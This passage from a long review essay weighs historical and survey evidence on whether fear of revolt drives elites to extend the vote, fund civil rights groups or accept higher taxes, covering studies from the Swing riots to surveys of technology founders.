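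Two further results fit the theory. Revolutions had more effect on nearby countries. The effect was about 2.8 percentage points where the two capitals were 300 km apart, but only 0.5 where they were 1,500 km apart. Revolutions also had less effect where incomes were more unequal and the elite had more to lose from democracy. By these estimates, the effect disappears at a Gini coefficient of about 0.53, and the countries with data ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. Models with repression predict this pattern, but reliable figures on inequality exist for only some of the countries.

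The biggest problem is that news of a revolution reaches almost every country in the same year. Country and year alone account for 98 percent of the variation in the simplest count of foreign revolutions, so the method can barely separate the effect of a revolution from that of anything else that happened across Europe that year, such as a recession. Weighting revolutions by distance lowers the figure to 87 percent. When Aidt and Jensen controlled for everything that affected all countries in a given year, the weighted estimate remained positive but was significant only at the 10 percent level, or at the 5 percent level if they allowed a year for reform to follow.

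They also tested whether the spread of liberal ideas could explain the results. They counted how many of 371 notable liberal and radical authors lived in each country, and how many had moved abroad from it. Neither count had a significant effect, and the effect of foreign revolutions remained. This is some evidence against the spread of ideas as an explanation, but the number of famous authors is a crude guide to what ministers or voters believed.

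Countries may also have differed in ways that nobody measured. Aidt and Jensen calculate that such differences would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. These figures are reassuring only if the measured differences are important causes of reform, but most of them, including schooling and urbanisation, had little effect in the study.

These data do not distinguish a government that arrested its own radicals in response to a foreign revolution from one that did nothing. Aidt and Jensen had figures for spending on police, defence and social programmes for only part of the period, and found no significant link between this spending and the vote. Their estimates therefore provide little evidence of how often fear led to repression instead of reform.

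### The Swing riots and the election of 1831

*Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck 2015) avoids some of these problems by comparing places within one country. Educated people throughout England had heard about the French revolution of July 1830, but only some lived near riots.

The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and ended the following spring. Farm labourers burned haystacks, destroyed threshing machines and demanded money from farmers and clergymen. Most of the riots took place between two general elections. The second, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on the Reform Bill, because the Whigs and Radicals supported the bill and nearly all the Tories opposed it. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies.

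The Whigs and Radicals increased their share of English seats from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Each additional riot nearby raised their share in a constituency by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier election results, patronage and the local economy. Riots between 50 and 75 km away had no significant effect. Riots also had no significant relationship with the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of the rise in seats to the riots, although their figures imply 38 percent.

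Their other methods give larger estimates. The reformers' share was about 14 percentage points higher in constituencies that had more than one riot than in similar ones that had one or none. They also used each constituency's distance from Sevenoaks, the village where the riots began, to predict how many riots it would have. The riots spread along the roads, so places closer to Sevenoaks had more of them, for reasons that probably had little to do with local support for reform.

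This last method gives an effect of 2.5 percentage points per riot. With an average of 9.5 riots per constituency, that comes to 24 points, much more than the whole rise. Taken literally, it means the reformers would have lost seats without the riots. The estimate is also fragile. When Aidt and Franck added latitude and longitude to the calculation, distance from Sevenoaks no longer predicted the riots well, although a test designed for this problem still found an effect.

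Sympathy for the labourers is a poor explanation for the result, because they could not vote and the bill offered them nothing. Aidt and Franck think that voters feared an alliance between the labourers and radical politicians, and expected a limited reform to satisfy the middle-class and upper-class critics who might lead it. If so, the concession went to the possible leaders of a revolution rather than to the rioters.

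Not all the voters belonged to an elite, however. Many county voters were tenant farmers, whose machines and haystacks the rioters had attacked, and many town voters were lower middle class. Landlords and other patrons influenced or controlled many of the seats, but the results do not show how far these patrons had changed their minds.

The election was also only one of five points at which the bill could have failed. The Commons had approved it in March 1831 by a single vote, 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck accept that their study cannot explain why the Whig leaders wanted reform. They think Parliament would eventually have reformed itself without the riots, but not in 1832.

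### Droughts and riots in Africa

Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, describe a similar study of sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007. Riots and political change can share many causes, so the study used only the rioting that followed droughts. Riots brought on by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. This method works only if drought affects politics solely through riots. That is doubtful, because a drought can also reduce a government's revenue and leave it unable to pay its supporters.

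Aidt and colleagues also discuss an objection by the economist Roger Congleton, who points out that governments between 1830 and 1930 adopted most liberal reforms through their existing constitutional procedures, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing obvious. Aidt and colleagues reply that a shock produces reform only where economic and social conditions have already brought a country close to it. This is plausible, but unless researchers can say in advance which countries are close, they can explain any failed protest by saying that the country was not ready, which makes the theory harder to test.

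### Votes for workers and votes for women

If unrest is only a sign that a society is becoming more liberal, both women and workers should be more likely to gain the vote when unrest rises. If elites concede out of fear, unrest should mostly improve the chances of groups that might revolt.

Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, studied extensions of the vote throughout the world since the first representative institutions. He concluded from statistics and politicians' statements at the time that governments gave poorer classes the vote in response to revolutionary threats. Extending the vote to women seems to have depended on parties competing for support.

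Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, reaches a similar conclusion about women's suffrage. In 44 percent of the countries that enfranchised women, they gained the vote gradually, after some men had it. Politicians in these countries tended to support the change if they faced competition and expected women to vote for their party. In another 28 percent, a conqueror or colonial power imposed the reform, so the local elite's motives may have mattered little.

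The contrast between workers and women favours the view that elites extended the vote out of fear, but the evidence about workers has gaps. According to Aidt and Jensen, Przeworski measured the threat by demonstrations, riots and strikes, most of which took place after the First World War, when many European workers could already vote. He relied on simple correlations between unrest and reform to keep as many cases as possible, but these do not account for other causes. He left out cases in which governments took the vote away, so his results do not show whether people who won it by threatening unrest kept it.

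War is another possible cause. Aidt and Jensen found that being at war increased the share of people who could vote by 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points, although it did not help predict when major reforms would happen. Basu and Boix (2022) found that the First World War and declining inequality were crucial to democratisation in Britain. Przeworski, by contrast, found that the size of a country's army made no difference. The effect of the First World War is especially hard to separate from the effect of fear of revolution in 1917 and 1918, when governments faced both.

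### Fear among employers and investors

In *Reforming to Survive* (2022), the political scientists Magnus Rasmussen and Carl Henrik Knutsen examine how elites outside Russia reacted to the Bolshevik revolution. They focus on working hours and social benefits, which elites could offer without giving up political power.

Rasmussen and Knutsen measured the threat of revolution in each country by whether its radical groups had representatives at the 1919 founding congress of the Comintern, the international organisation of communist parties. Countries facing a greater threat by this measure expanded their social policies much more than others did. Rasmussen and Knutsen also used Norwegian archives and found that elites there had become more afraid of revolution and had made concessions in response.

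The Comintern measure may partly reflect the strength of each country's labour movement. A movement strong enough to have representatives in Moscow might have won shorter hours through strikes or elections even if nobody feared a revolution. The Norwegian archives help with this problem, but only for Norway.

Some of the differences between countries lasted for decades, perhaps because voters who benefited from the programmes defended them, or because the Soviet Union's survival prolonged the threat.

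Dasgupta and Ziblatt (2015), in *How Did Britain Democratize?*, use the price of British government bonds to measure investors' fears. The bonds, known as consols, paid £3 a year with no end date. A consol bought for £90 would yield 3.3 percent. If investors became nervous and the price fell to £75, the yield would rise to 4 percent. Because consols traded frequently, Dasgupta and Ziblatt could track investors' confidence during a political crisis.

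Yields rose before the Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884 and fell afterwards. They also fell after the government repressed the Chartists, who had campaigned for votes for all men. Investors therefore seem to have found both concession and repression reassuring, as the theory predicts if either could end the danger.

But yields may have risen for reasons other than fear of revolution. Dasgupta and Ziblatt also read the financial press and found that investors worried about political deadlock as well as unrest. Some may have feared the reform itself, although that would make it harder to explain why yields fell after Parliament passed it. Bondholders did not decide whether to reform, so their fears are only indirect evidence of what ministers and landowners thought.

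### Representation and emancipation in Russia

In 1864 the Russian government created elected district councils, the zemstvos, with separate seats for landowners, townspeople and peasant communities. The peasants' share of seats varied between districts. The published version of *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel, Gehlbach and Nafziger, 2018) compares this share with how often peasants had rebelled in the preceding decade.

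Records of peasant unrest are incomplete, and the same local conditions could have affected both unrest and representation. Dower and colleagues therefore used only the differences in unrest that they could trace to how common serfdom had been and how religiously divided the population was. Their finding that peasants received fewer seats in districts with more unrest may still partly reflect serfdom itself, because nobles may have had more influence over the new councils where they had owned many serfs.

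This result and the finding that revolutions abroad led governments to widen the vote both fit the prediction that frequent threats make lasting concessions less likely. A foreign revolution is usually a rare shock, while Dower and colleagues measured how often unrest returned.

Russia's emancipation of the serfs in 1861 lets researchers test whether a concession calms the people who receive it. Tsar Alexander II had warned Moscow's nobles in 1856 that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to be abolished from below. *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen 2015) compares unrest among the serfs he freed with unrest among other peasants, before and after the reform.

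Disturbances among the former serfs increased sharply. Finkel and colleagues attribute this to disappointment with the reform and to higher expectations of what peasants could achieve by acting together. Many at first had to keep working for or paying their old masters, and they faced decades of payments for their land. The state was too weak to carry out the reform by itself, so the nobles who stood to lose from it strongly influenced how it worked.

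The comparison is stronger than a count of disturbances before and after 1861, because anything that affected all peasants equally, such as a poor harvest, should not change the difference between the two groups. But officials may have watched the former serfs more closely after the reform and recorded more of their protests. The results also concern local disturbances, which can increase without a revolution becoming more likely. Nobody knows how much unrest there would have been if serfdom had continued another twenty years.

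Fear may still explain why the tsar offered the reform, even though the reform failed to calm the peasants. A ruler may promise a concession to protect the whole elite, while each landowner tries to give up as little as possible. The promise raises the public's hopes, but the public then receives less than it was promised.

### Whether governments could redistribute

The 2000 model assumes that an elite can tax the rich and pay the poor whenever it wants. In *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*, Zissimos describes evidence that many governments could not do this. A 2009 study by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that countries in Europe and elsewhere typically had no redistributive domestic taxation before they extended the vote.

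Taxing incomes requires officials, records and some way to punish people who do not pay. The economists Tim Besley and Torsten Persson argue that an elite may choose not to build such a system, because a later government could use it to redistribute the elite's wealth. An elite can resist redistribution in this way long before anyone demands a tax.

An elite might have extended the vote because it had no practical way to pay the poor, rather than because the poor would have doubted its promises. Reform would follow unrest under either explanation, so studies of riots and revolutions cannot show which is correct. Under the first explanation, new voters would have had to wait for redistribution while their government built a tax system. The slow rise in British taxes after 1867 is consistent with this.

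Britain had some means of redistribution before most men could vote. Parishes paid poor relief long before 1832, and Parliament brought in an income tax in 1842, 25 years before the Second Reform Act of 1867. A lack of fiscal capacity therefore explains that reform less well than it explains reforms in countries with no such taxes.

Governments could also use tariffs. Lowering the tariff on imported grain makes bread cheaper and reduces landowners' income, and it doesn't require a new tax office. Zissimos argues that the British and Prussian elites used trade policy in this way to delay democracy. But a government can raise the tariff again once the danger has passed, so the public has the same reason to doubt this concession as any other transfer. In his model, trade policy is enough to prevent a revolution under some conditions, but under others the elite must extend the vote.

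### Threats that never become unrest

An elite that concedes early may prevent the protests that researchers use to measure the threat. Suppose 100 countries face a serious threat of revolution and another 100 do not. Fifty of the threatened elites concede before anyone protests. The other 50 refuse and face riots, after which 10 of them concede. None of the unthreatened elites faces riots, and five of them reform for other reasons.

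| Group | Countries | Reforms | Share that reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious threat | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| No serious threat | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Riots | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| No riots | 150 | 55 | 37% |

In this invented example, a serious threat makes reform 12 times as likely. But a researcher who could see only the riots would conclude the opposite, because reform is less common in countries that had them. Studies that rely on domestic protest may therefore understate how often fear leads to reform. Foreign revolutions are a better measure in this respect, since a government cannot prevent them by making concessions at home.

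Reform, or the expectation of it, can also cause protest, because people have more reason to demonstrate if they think the government is about to give way. This is unlikely to explain the Swing riots, which began while a Tory government opposed to reform was in office. Aidt and Jensen checked the dates of the European reforms and found that the revolutions of 1820, 1830 and 1848 came before the suffrage reforms they appeared to cause. The only exception was Switzerland, where constitutional reform had begun after a civil war in 1847.

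It is also uncertain how long a threat of revolt lasts. Aidt and Jensen looked for reforms in the year of a foreign revolution or the year after it. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) models people who become willing to revolt after a sharp fall in living standards but gradually get used to being poorer. With plausible parameter values, the danger lasts between four and nine years. An elite might then concede several years after the shock, too late for a study of one or two years to link them. It might also make temporary payments and wait for the danger to pass. The estimate depends on research into how quickly people's happiness adapts to change, so it is only a rough guide to how long they remain willing to revolt.

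## Records of what wealthy donors funded

Unlike a reform, which needs the consent of many people, a gift may need the consent of only one donor or a small board. Ledgers, minutes and letters can show the amount, date and terms of a gift, and sometimes what a donor declined to fund.

The timing of a grant is not enough to establish the donor's motive. If a foundation first funds a civil rights group a month after a riot, its trustees may be trying to prevent another riot. But the riot may also have made them notice an injustice, or they may have seen a chance to influence a group that needed money.

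A donor who gives to prevent disorder should favour groups that might reduce unrest, and should lose interest when the danger fades. A donor moved by sympathy has less reason to do either. A donor who wants control should attach conditions, and the recipient's plans should change to fit them.

### Moderate groups and their militant rivals

In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), the sociologist Herbert Haines asked whether militants helped or harmed the finances of moderate civil rights groups. He measured outside income, such as money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government. His 1988 book covered seven organisations between 1952 and 1970. The National Urban League, which worked on jobs and housing, was the most moderate, and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) was the most radical.

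Morgan (1990) reports in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book, that the moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957. Income for the movement as a whole rose dramatically in the 1960s, but after 1965 it generally fell for the two most radical groups, SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE). Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money, a positive radical flank effect.

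Because total income rose, donors cannot simply have moved the same money from militants to moderates. But the moderates' income started rising several years before the large urban riots of the 1960s, so fear of riots cannot explain the first increase. That fear better explains the years after 1965, when cities burned and the moderates' income rose while the militants' fell. Even then, some donors may have stopped giving to SNCC because they had admired its nonviolence and disliked its turn to Black Power.

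The figures are also incomplete. Morgan reports that Haines had to estimate or leave out 46 percent of the outside income. Haines also had no income figures for the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, although his argument relies on them as the alternative that made moderates more acceptable.

More money for moderates does not necessarily mean more success. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that a simultaneous armed struggle did not improve a campaign's chances and tended to coincide with lower participation. They also describe ways militants might help moderates, such as making them seem less threatening to elites or attracting outside support for them. The campaigns had aims such as overthrowing a government, so the result may not apply to a movement seeking new laws.

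### Foundations that followed protest

In *Channeling Black Insurgency*, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert (1986) asked whether foundations had started the civil rights movement or reacted to it, and found that grants mostly followed protest. Much of the money went to professional organisations, which rely on paid staff such as lawyers rather than members who march. They called this channelling. In their view, professional groups helped secure the movement's gains but could not replace mass protest.

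Jenkins reached a similar conclusion in later work with Abigail Halcli, which described foundation support as "overwhelmingly reactive" (quoted in Michael Barker, *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*). Reactive giving is consistent with motives of insurance, sympathy or control. It is also hard to tell how far foundations changed the movement. Minkoff (1995) found that both outside funding and the level of protest helped explain when new national Black organisations formed between 1955 and 1985.

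Some foundations gave to the civil rights movement before there was much disorder to fear. The Field Foundation supported the Highlander Folk School, which trained civil rights organisers, from the 1950s. Success must have looked unlikely then. *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), a study by NCRP, which monitors foundations, finds no sign even in 1959 that Congress would pass an effective civil rights law. Conviction explains these gifts better than fear does. The gifts were also small, and Inside Philanthropy cites an estimate by Sean Dobson that four leading foundations gave civil rights groups $4 million in all, most of it after 1961.

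The Ford Foundation, then the largest in the world, gave the Urban League slightly more than that in 1970 alone. Between 1965 and 1970, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 percent to 40 percent of Ford's domestic spending, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which holds the foundation's records.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | National Urban League | $600,000 | New headquarters |
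| 1966 | National Urban League | $1.5 million | Housing projects |
| 1966 | NAACP Legal Defense Fund | $1 million | Legal aid for the poor |
| 1967 | Cleveland branch of CORE | $475,000 | Work including voter registration |
| 1969 | NAACP Legal Defense Fund | $1.15 million | General support |

Ford Foundation staff left unusually direct evidence of their motives. In 1965 Christopher Edley, the foundation's first Black programme officer, wrote of using grants to "reduce the dominant role of the man in the street". A 1967 staff paper proposed to help CORE and Martin Luther King's organisation design "rational, goal-oriented programs of constructive action". Both statements are more consistent with insurance and control as motives than with sympathy.

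But Edley was trying to persuade Ford's president, Henry Heald, who strongly opposed funding civil rights. Edley may have wanted to help the movement and chosen the argument most likely to work on Heald. McGeorge Bundy replaced Heald in 1966 and made racial equality a priority, so some of the increase may reflect the change of leader.

Ford's grants are also weak evidence about what rich people will pay for their own safety, because the money no longer belonged to any individual. If a grant made revolt less likely, the trustees shared the benefit without spending their own money, so they had much less reason than a private donor to free ride.

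The Ford Foundation's Cleveland grant paid for voter registration in Black neighbourhoods and caused a national outcry. White supremacists threatened to boycott Ford cars, although the foundation was independent of the company. McGeorge Bundy, the foundation's president, had to defend it before Congress in 1969, and that year's Tax Reform Act restricted how foundations could fund voter registration.

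Another possible explanation for channelling is that foundations preferred litigation after 1969 because it carried less legal risk, whatever they thought of protest. The legal scholar David Pozen has suggested that tax law had this effect. Witt (2025) is less sure. He argues in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* that if a movement needs lawsuits and marches in fixed proportions, cheaper lawsuits will leave it with more money for both.

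### Who chose the NAACP's priorities?

The strongest evidence for control through grants comes from a donor who did not want to protect his fortune. In 1919 Charles Garland refused a million-dollar inheritance because he objected to the economic system that had produced it. He later accepted the money to give it away through the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. He told its directors not to use grants to control anyone's policy.

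In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Francis argues that they did so anyway. She calls it "movement capture" when private funders use their money to influence what a movement works on. In her account, the fund moved the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) from fighting lynching to fighting school segregation.

The fund's first grants to the NAACP were $2,500 in October 1922 and $865.50 the following January, to publicise an anti-lynching bill. No foundation or donor had previously given the NAACP as much as $1,000. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, the NAACP's secretary and the fund's only Black director, advised the fund to put the campaign against lynching first. He listed help with school funding last among his five recommendations.

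In May 1929 the directors stopped accepting applications and began designing projects themselves. A committee of Johnson and two white directors, Morris Ernst and Lewis Gannett, then proposed a grant to the NAACP of about $300,000, with only $10,000 for work on lynching. A smaller plan in 1930 offered $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railway cars, juries and housing, but included no campaign against racial violence. The board approved this plan six to five.

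Francis read the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often it discussed each issue. Racial violence was the most discussed issue every year until 1931, after which discussion of education rose sharply. She also found letters showing tension over the 1930 plan. Walter White of the NAACP told Ernst that if he explained what he wanted, "I will give you what you want." When White sent a draft, he added that he had "no pride of authorship".

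These letters show that Ernst had great influence and that White resented it. But in the passages Francis quotes, White complains about vague instructions and repeated requests for costs, and does not object to education itself. Johnson also sat on the committee that drew up the plan, though he may have had little choice if he wanted the money.

Lynching had also become less common. The Tuskegee Institute counted 76 Black victims in 1919 and 7 in 1929, though the number rose again in 1930. The NAACP might therefore have looked for other causes even without the grant.

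The Depression cut the fund's assets, which was a major reason the plan narrowed from four issues to one. In 1933 the directors approved only $10,000. Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's lawyer, concluded in 1934 that this could not pay for national campaigns on both schools and transport, and recommended schools. The lawsuits that followed led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. There is therefore stronger evidence that the fund took racial violence out of the plan than that it alone made education the NAACP's main cause.

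Other scholars think the NAACP's leaders changed direction to keep the organisation alive. Francis accepts that the leaders needed money but says this explanation ignores how little bargaining power Black leaders had with white donors. Witt once argued that the NAACP had captured the fund. He now thinks neither captured the other, and that both changed through working together. He also points out that Communists and their allies on the fund's board opposed the grant because they preferred more radical Black groups.

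The directors who supported the grant hoped it would lead to "a revolution in the economic life" of the country. They redirected a movement with no apparent fear of revolt, so a donor's control over one is not in itself evidence that the donor wants to protect the existing order.

### Carnegie and Rockefeller

Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller gave away enormous sums during decades of violent strikes, but both had begun giving, or had planned to, before the conflicts most closely associated with them. Carnegie resolved in a private note in 1868, at 33, to spend his surplus income on good causes, nine years before the first great national railway strike.

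In his 1889 essay *Wealth*, Carnegie described philanthropy as a way to reconcile rich and poor, so he had social peace in mind. He also argued that a rich man could do more good by spending his surplus on public institutions than by distributing it in small amounts. Funding libraries, unlike raising wages, let him decide how the money was spent.

In 1892 a battle between strikers and hired guards at Carnegie's Homestead steelworks killed at least ten people. Carnegie was in Scotland, but he supported his manager, Henry Clay Frick, in breaking the union. He gave Homestead a library in 1898 and set aside $4 million for injured workers and pensions in 1901. By then he had defeated the union and sold the company, so guilt or concern for his reputation explains these gifts better than fear of his own workers.

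John D. Rockefeller recorded his charitable gifts in a ledger from 1855, when he was a teenage clerk. He established the Rockefeller Foundation in 1913, after several years of planning. In April 1914, Colorado militiamen and company guards attacked a camp of striking miners at Ludlow, and about 20 people died, including 11 children. The Rockefellers were the largest shareholders in the main coal company involved. Shortly before the attack, his son, John D. Rockefeller Jr., had told a congressional committee that he would rather lose his investment than give in to the union.

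After Ludlow, the foundation hired William Lyon Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister, to study industrial relations. He helped Rockefeller Jr. design a plan that let miners elect representatives to meet managers but did not recognise their union. The plan's timing and content suggest a limited concession under pressure from Congress and the newspapers as well as from miners. Frank Walsh, who later joined the Garland Fund's board, led a federal inquiry that obtained Rockefeller Jr.'s letters and publicised his support for the company during the strike.

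### Millionaires who ask for higher taxes

Few rich people have stated the insurance motive as clearly as Hanauer did in his 2014 essay. The millionaires who write to the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, mostly make other arguments.

In January 2022, more than 100 people signed a letter claiming that the tax system had destroyed trust between elites and the public, and that restoring that trust "requires taxing the rich" (quoted in Taylor, 2022). In 2024, more than 250 signed a letter complaining that leaders had failed for three years to tell them when extreme wealth would be taxed (reported in DW's *Davos*, 2024).

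The 2026 letter *Time to Win* had nearly 400 signatories from 24 countries, according to Fortune (2026). Patriotic Millionaires, a group of wealthy Americans who campaign for higher taxes on the rich, organised it with Millionaires for Humanity and Oxfam. The signatories accused the very rich of buying up democracies. In the text published by The Wire, they warned that society was "dangerously teetering off the edge of a precipice". The danger they describe most clearly is rule by the rich, though the warning could also refer to revolt.

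About 60 million people worldwide have at least $1 million, according to UBS's *Global Wealth Report* (2025), so roughly one in 150,000 of them signed. Several hundred thousand people have at least $30 million, and even if every signatory were that rich, fewer than one in 500 of this group would have signed. The low share does not show that the other millionaires are opposed, because the organisers could not have asked most of them and polls of millionaires find much wider support for such taxes.

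Signing a letter also costs very little. The proposed tax would prevent free riding, but nobody has to pay it until a government acts, and some signatories might not have to pay even then. Many proposed wealth taxes start at tens of millions of dollars or more, so a person with $5 million can ask governments to "tax the super rich" without expecting to pay.

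## Surveys and experiments with wealthy people

The millionaires who sign open letters choose to take part, so they may differ from other rich people. Surveys can reach a broader group, but the very rich are few and rarely respond.

Strehl-Pessina, Bergolo and Leites (2025), in *Beyond Income*, point out that the World Values Survey has about 2,500 American respondents, so only about 25 belong to the top 1 percent. The United States has roughly 1,000 billionaires among some 265 million adults, so a random sample would need about 265,000 people to include one on average.

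Researchers define "wealthy" broadly enough to find respondents, often as having $1 million in assets or an income of $250,000. Someone with $1 billion who earns 5 percent on it makes $50 million a year, 200 times that income.

Views on redistribution may change at still higher incomes. Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Whose preferences matter for redistribution*, found that Americans with incomes above $750,000 wanted about as much redistribution as those with $150,000 to $200,000, although support kept falling as incomes rose. In Uruguay, by contrast, Strehl-Pessina and colleagues found that support hardly changed across most of the income range and then dropped at the top 1 percent. We can only guess whether either result applies to billionaires.

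### Millionaires' views on taxes

For *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans*, Page, Bartels and Seawright (2013) interviewed 83 people in the Chicago area whose median wealth was $7.5 million, a richer sample than most researchers have reached. Of these, 17 percent agreed that the government should redistribute wealth by heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52 percent of the general public. The gap is too large to be explained by the small sample, but wealthy people elsewhere may hold different views.

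Polls of millionaires have found much more support. In 2024 the polling company Survation surveyed more than 2,300 people in G20 countries who had over $1 million to invest, and 74 percent supported higher taxes on wealth. Patriotic Millionaires, which campaigns for such taxes, paid for the poll. But in a 2019 poll for the business channel CNBC, which was not campaigning for them, 60 percent of American millionaires also supported a tax on wealth above $50 million.

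Most of these respondents would not have paid the taxes they were asked about. In the Survation poll, 75 percent supported an annual 2 percent tax on billionaires, but only 58 percent supported the same tax on people with more than $10 million. Self-interest would explain the difference, since more of the respondents had or hoped to have $10 million than $1 billion. Some may also have thought it fairer to tax only billionaires.

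### Technology founders

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed founders and chief executives of technology companies in February 2017. They contacted 4,245 people from an industry database, received 691 replies, and analysed the 603 from US citizens and residents. The typical respondent was a millionaire who had founded a company with about 100 employees.

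These founders strongly favoured redistribution. Among them, 83 percent supported higher taxes on people earning more than $1 million a year, and 82 percent supported universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes. But 82 percent also thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74 percent wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18 percent of Democratic donors. The table shows which of four general positions each group chose.

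| Position | Technology founders | Millionaires in the general public | Democratic donors | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes, regulate business tightly | 17.9% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 2.8% |
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes, don't regulate tightly | 60.1% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 20.9% |
| Regulate tightly, don't tax for social programmes | 2.8% | 9.1% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
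| Neither | 19.3% | 28.8% | 1.5% | 74.7% |

The column for other millionaires is only a rough guide, because it covers about 70 people who said they were millionaires.

Founders have an interest in opposing rules on their own businesses, so Broockman and colleagues tested whether they also opposed regulation on principle. They asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber, the taxi-hailing company, to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93 percent thought Uber's practice was fair and 96 percent thought the florists' was. Most Democrats and Republicans in the general public thought the florists' price rises were unfair. Founders also wanted to weaken public-sector unions nearly as much as private-sector ones, although public-sector unions have no direct effect on their companies.

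Computer science students at Stanford University had a similar mix of opinions. They had no companies to protect yet, though some no doubt expected to start one. The evidence that founders believe in free markets is therefore fairly strong, but the belief also serves their interests.

Their support for redistribution is harder to interpret. The questions were about taxes on annual earnings, but a founder's fortune usually consists of shares that produce little taxable income until the founder sells them. A founder could support these taxes and still oppose a tax on wealth, which would cost the founder far more. The survey is also nearly ten years old. In it, 75 percent of respondents said they had supported Hillary Clinton for president and 9 percent Donald Trump, but many technology leaders have changed their politics since.

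### Fairness and ideology

Rich people may oppose a tax because they would have to pay it, or because they think the existing distribution of income is fair. Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2019), in *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?*, tried to separate these reasons by asking people to divide money that was not their own. They compared 465 Americans in the top 5 percent (incomes above $250,000 or at least $1 million in financial assets) with 417 others.

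Each respondent could move money from the better-paid to the worse-paid of two online workers who had done the same task. Some respondents learned that the better performer had earned more, and others that chance alone had decided the pay. A third group learned that pay depended on performance, but with a 20 percent risk that a worker would receive a lower rating than they deserved.

The wealthy respondents moved less money. The difference between the two groups was largest when the inequality came from pure luck and smaller when it came from performance. *What the wealthy consider 'fair' may not be equal to others* (Wadley, 2023), a summary of the later published version, reports that people who accepted even inequality caused by luck were more than twice as common in the top 5 percent. Fairness preferences explained up to a third of the gap in tax attitudes between the wealthy and other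 Americans, and 45 percent of the gap in how they voted in the 2016 presidential election.

Yet the wealthy respondents gave a larger share of their income to charity than the others did, and were more willing to support good causes without expecting anything in return. This combination is hard to explain as a simple wish to keep money. It makes more sense if they wanted to choose who received their money, as Carnegie did, or enjoyed the warm glow of giving.

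Wealthy people who grew up rich had views close to the average American's. Those who made their own money, including entrepreneurs, were the most tolerant of inequality. The technology founders in the other survey had also mostly built their own companies, yet they favoured redistribution, so making a fortune does not have the same effect in every industry. Many of the founders may have held liberal views before they became rich.

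It is also unclear how much fairness preferences depend on self-interest. Cohn and colleagues measured these preferences after their respondents had become wealthy. People who have done well may come to believe that luck is a fair way to distribute income because that belief justifies their position.

Strehl-Pessina and colleagues found that a wider range of beliefs mattered in Uruguay. They matched survey answers with tax records, so they did not have to rely on self-reported incomes. Their sample included 230 workers in the top 1 percent and 6,670 in the rest of the top half. Those in the top 1 percent were 25 to 33 percent less likely to agree completely that the government should redistribute more.

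This gap remained after Strehl-Pessina and colleagues accounted for current income. It shrank by half and was no longer statistically significant once they also accounted for people's beliefs. Political ideology, belief in merit, perceptions of inequality and opinions about the government's efficiency contributed most, while altruism contributed little. Cohn and colleagues, by contrast, found that wealthy and other Americans had similar beliefs about hard work and similar attitudes to government. The studies may disagree because they compared different groups in different countries.

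Both results count against the idea that rich people oppose redistribution only because of what it would cost them this year. But current income is a crude measure of self-interest, especially for owners whose wealth grows without appearing as income. The part of the gap that beliefs don't explain is not necessarily self-interest either, since a short questionnaire measures beliefs imperfectly. That part could also include fear of unrest, which neither study tested as an explanation.

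In the Uruguayan survey, the top 1 percent were also less risk-averse than other people. If this holds more widely, elites may concede less to avoid a revolution than an average person would in their position. But the games used to measure risk aversion involved small sums, and people may be more cautious when they could lose everything.

### Who carries out the redistribution

Resmini and Rojas ran survey experiments with wealthy Colombians during the 2022 presidential election, which the left-wing candidate Gustavo Petro won. Respondents were more likely to support redistribution by a right-wing government than by a left-wing one. They expected the right to redistribute more efficiently and with less damage to the economy. The effect varied with respondents' ideology, but even left-wing respondents did not expect redistribution by the right to cause economic instability.

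This could be simple partisanship, but the rich also have a self-interested reason for it. A rich person who accepts a new tax has to consider what the government will do next. A right-wing government is more likely to stop there, while a left-wing one might use the money and authority it gains to demand more. This reverses the commitment problem, because the elite doubts that a concession will satisfy the people who receive it.

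If wealthy people in other countries think the same way, an elite should concede more readily while its allies are in office. It might even prefer a larger reform by its allies to a smaller one by its opponents. Bismarck's insurance laws and Disraeli's extension of the vote were reforms by conservatives, although each man had other reasons for acting.

### Fear of crime

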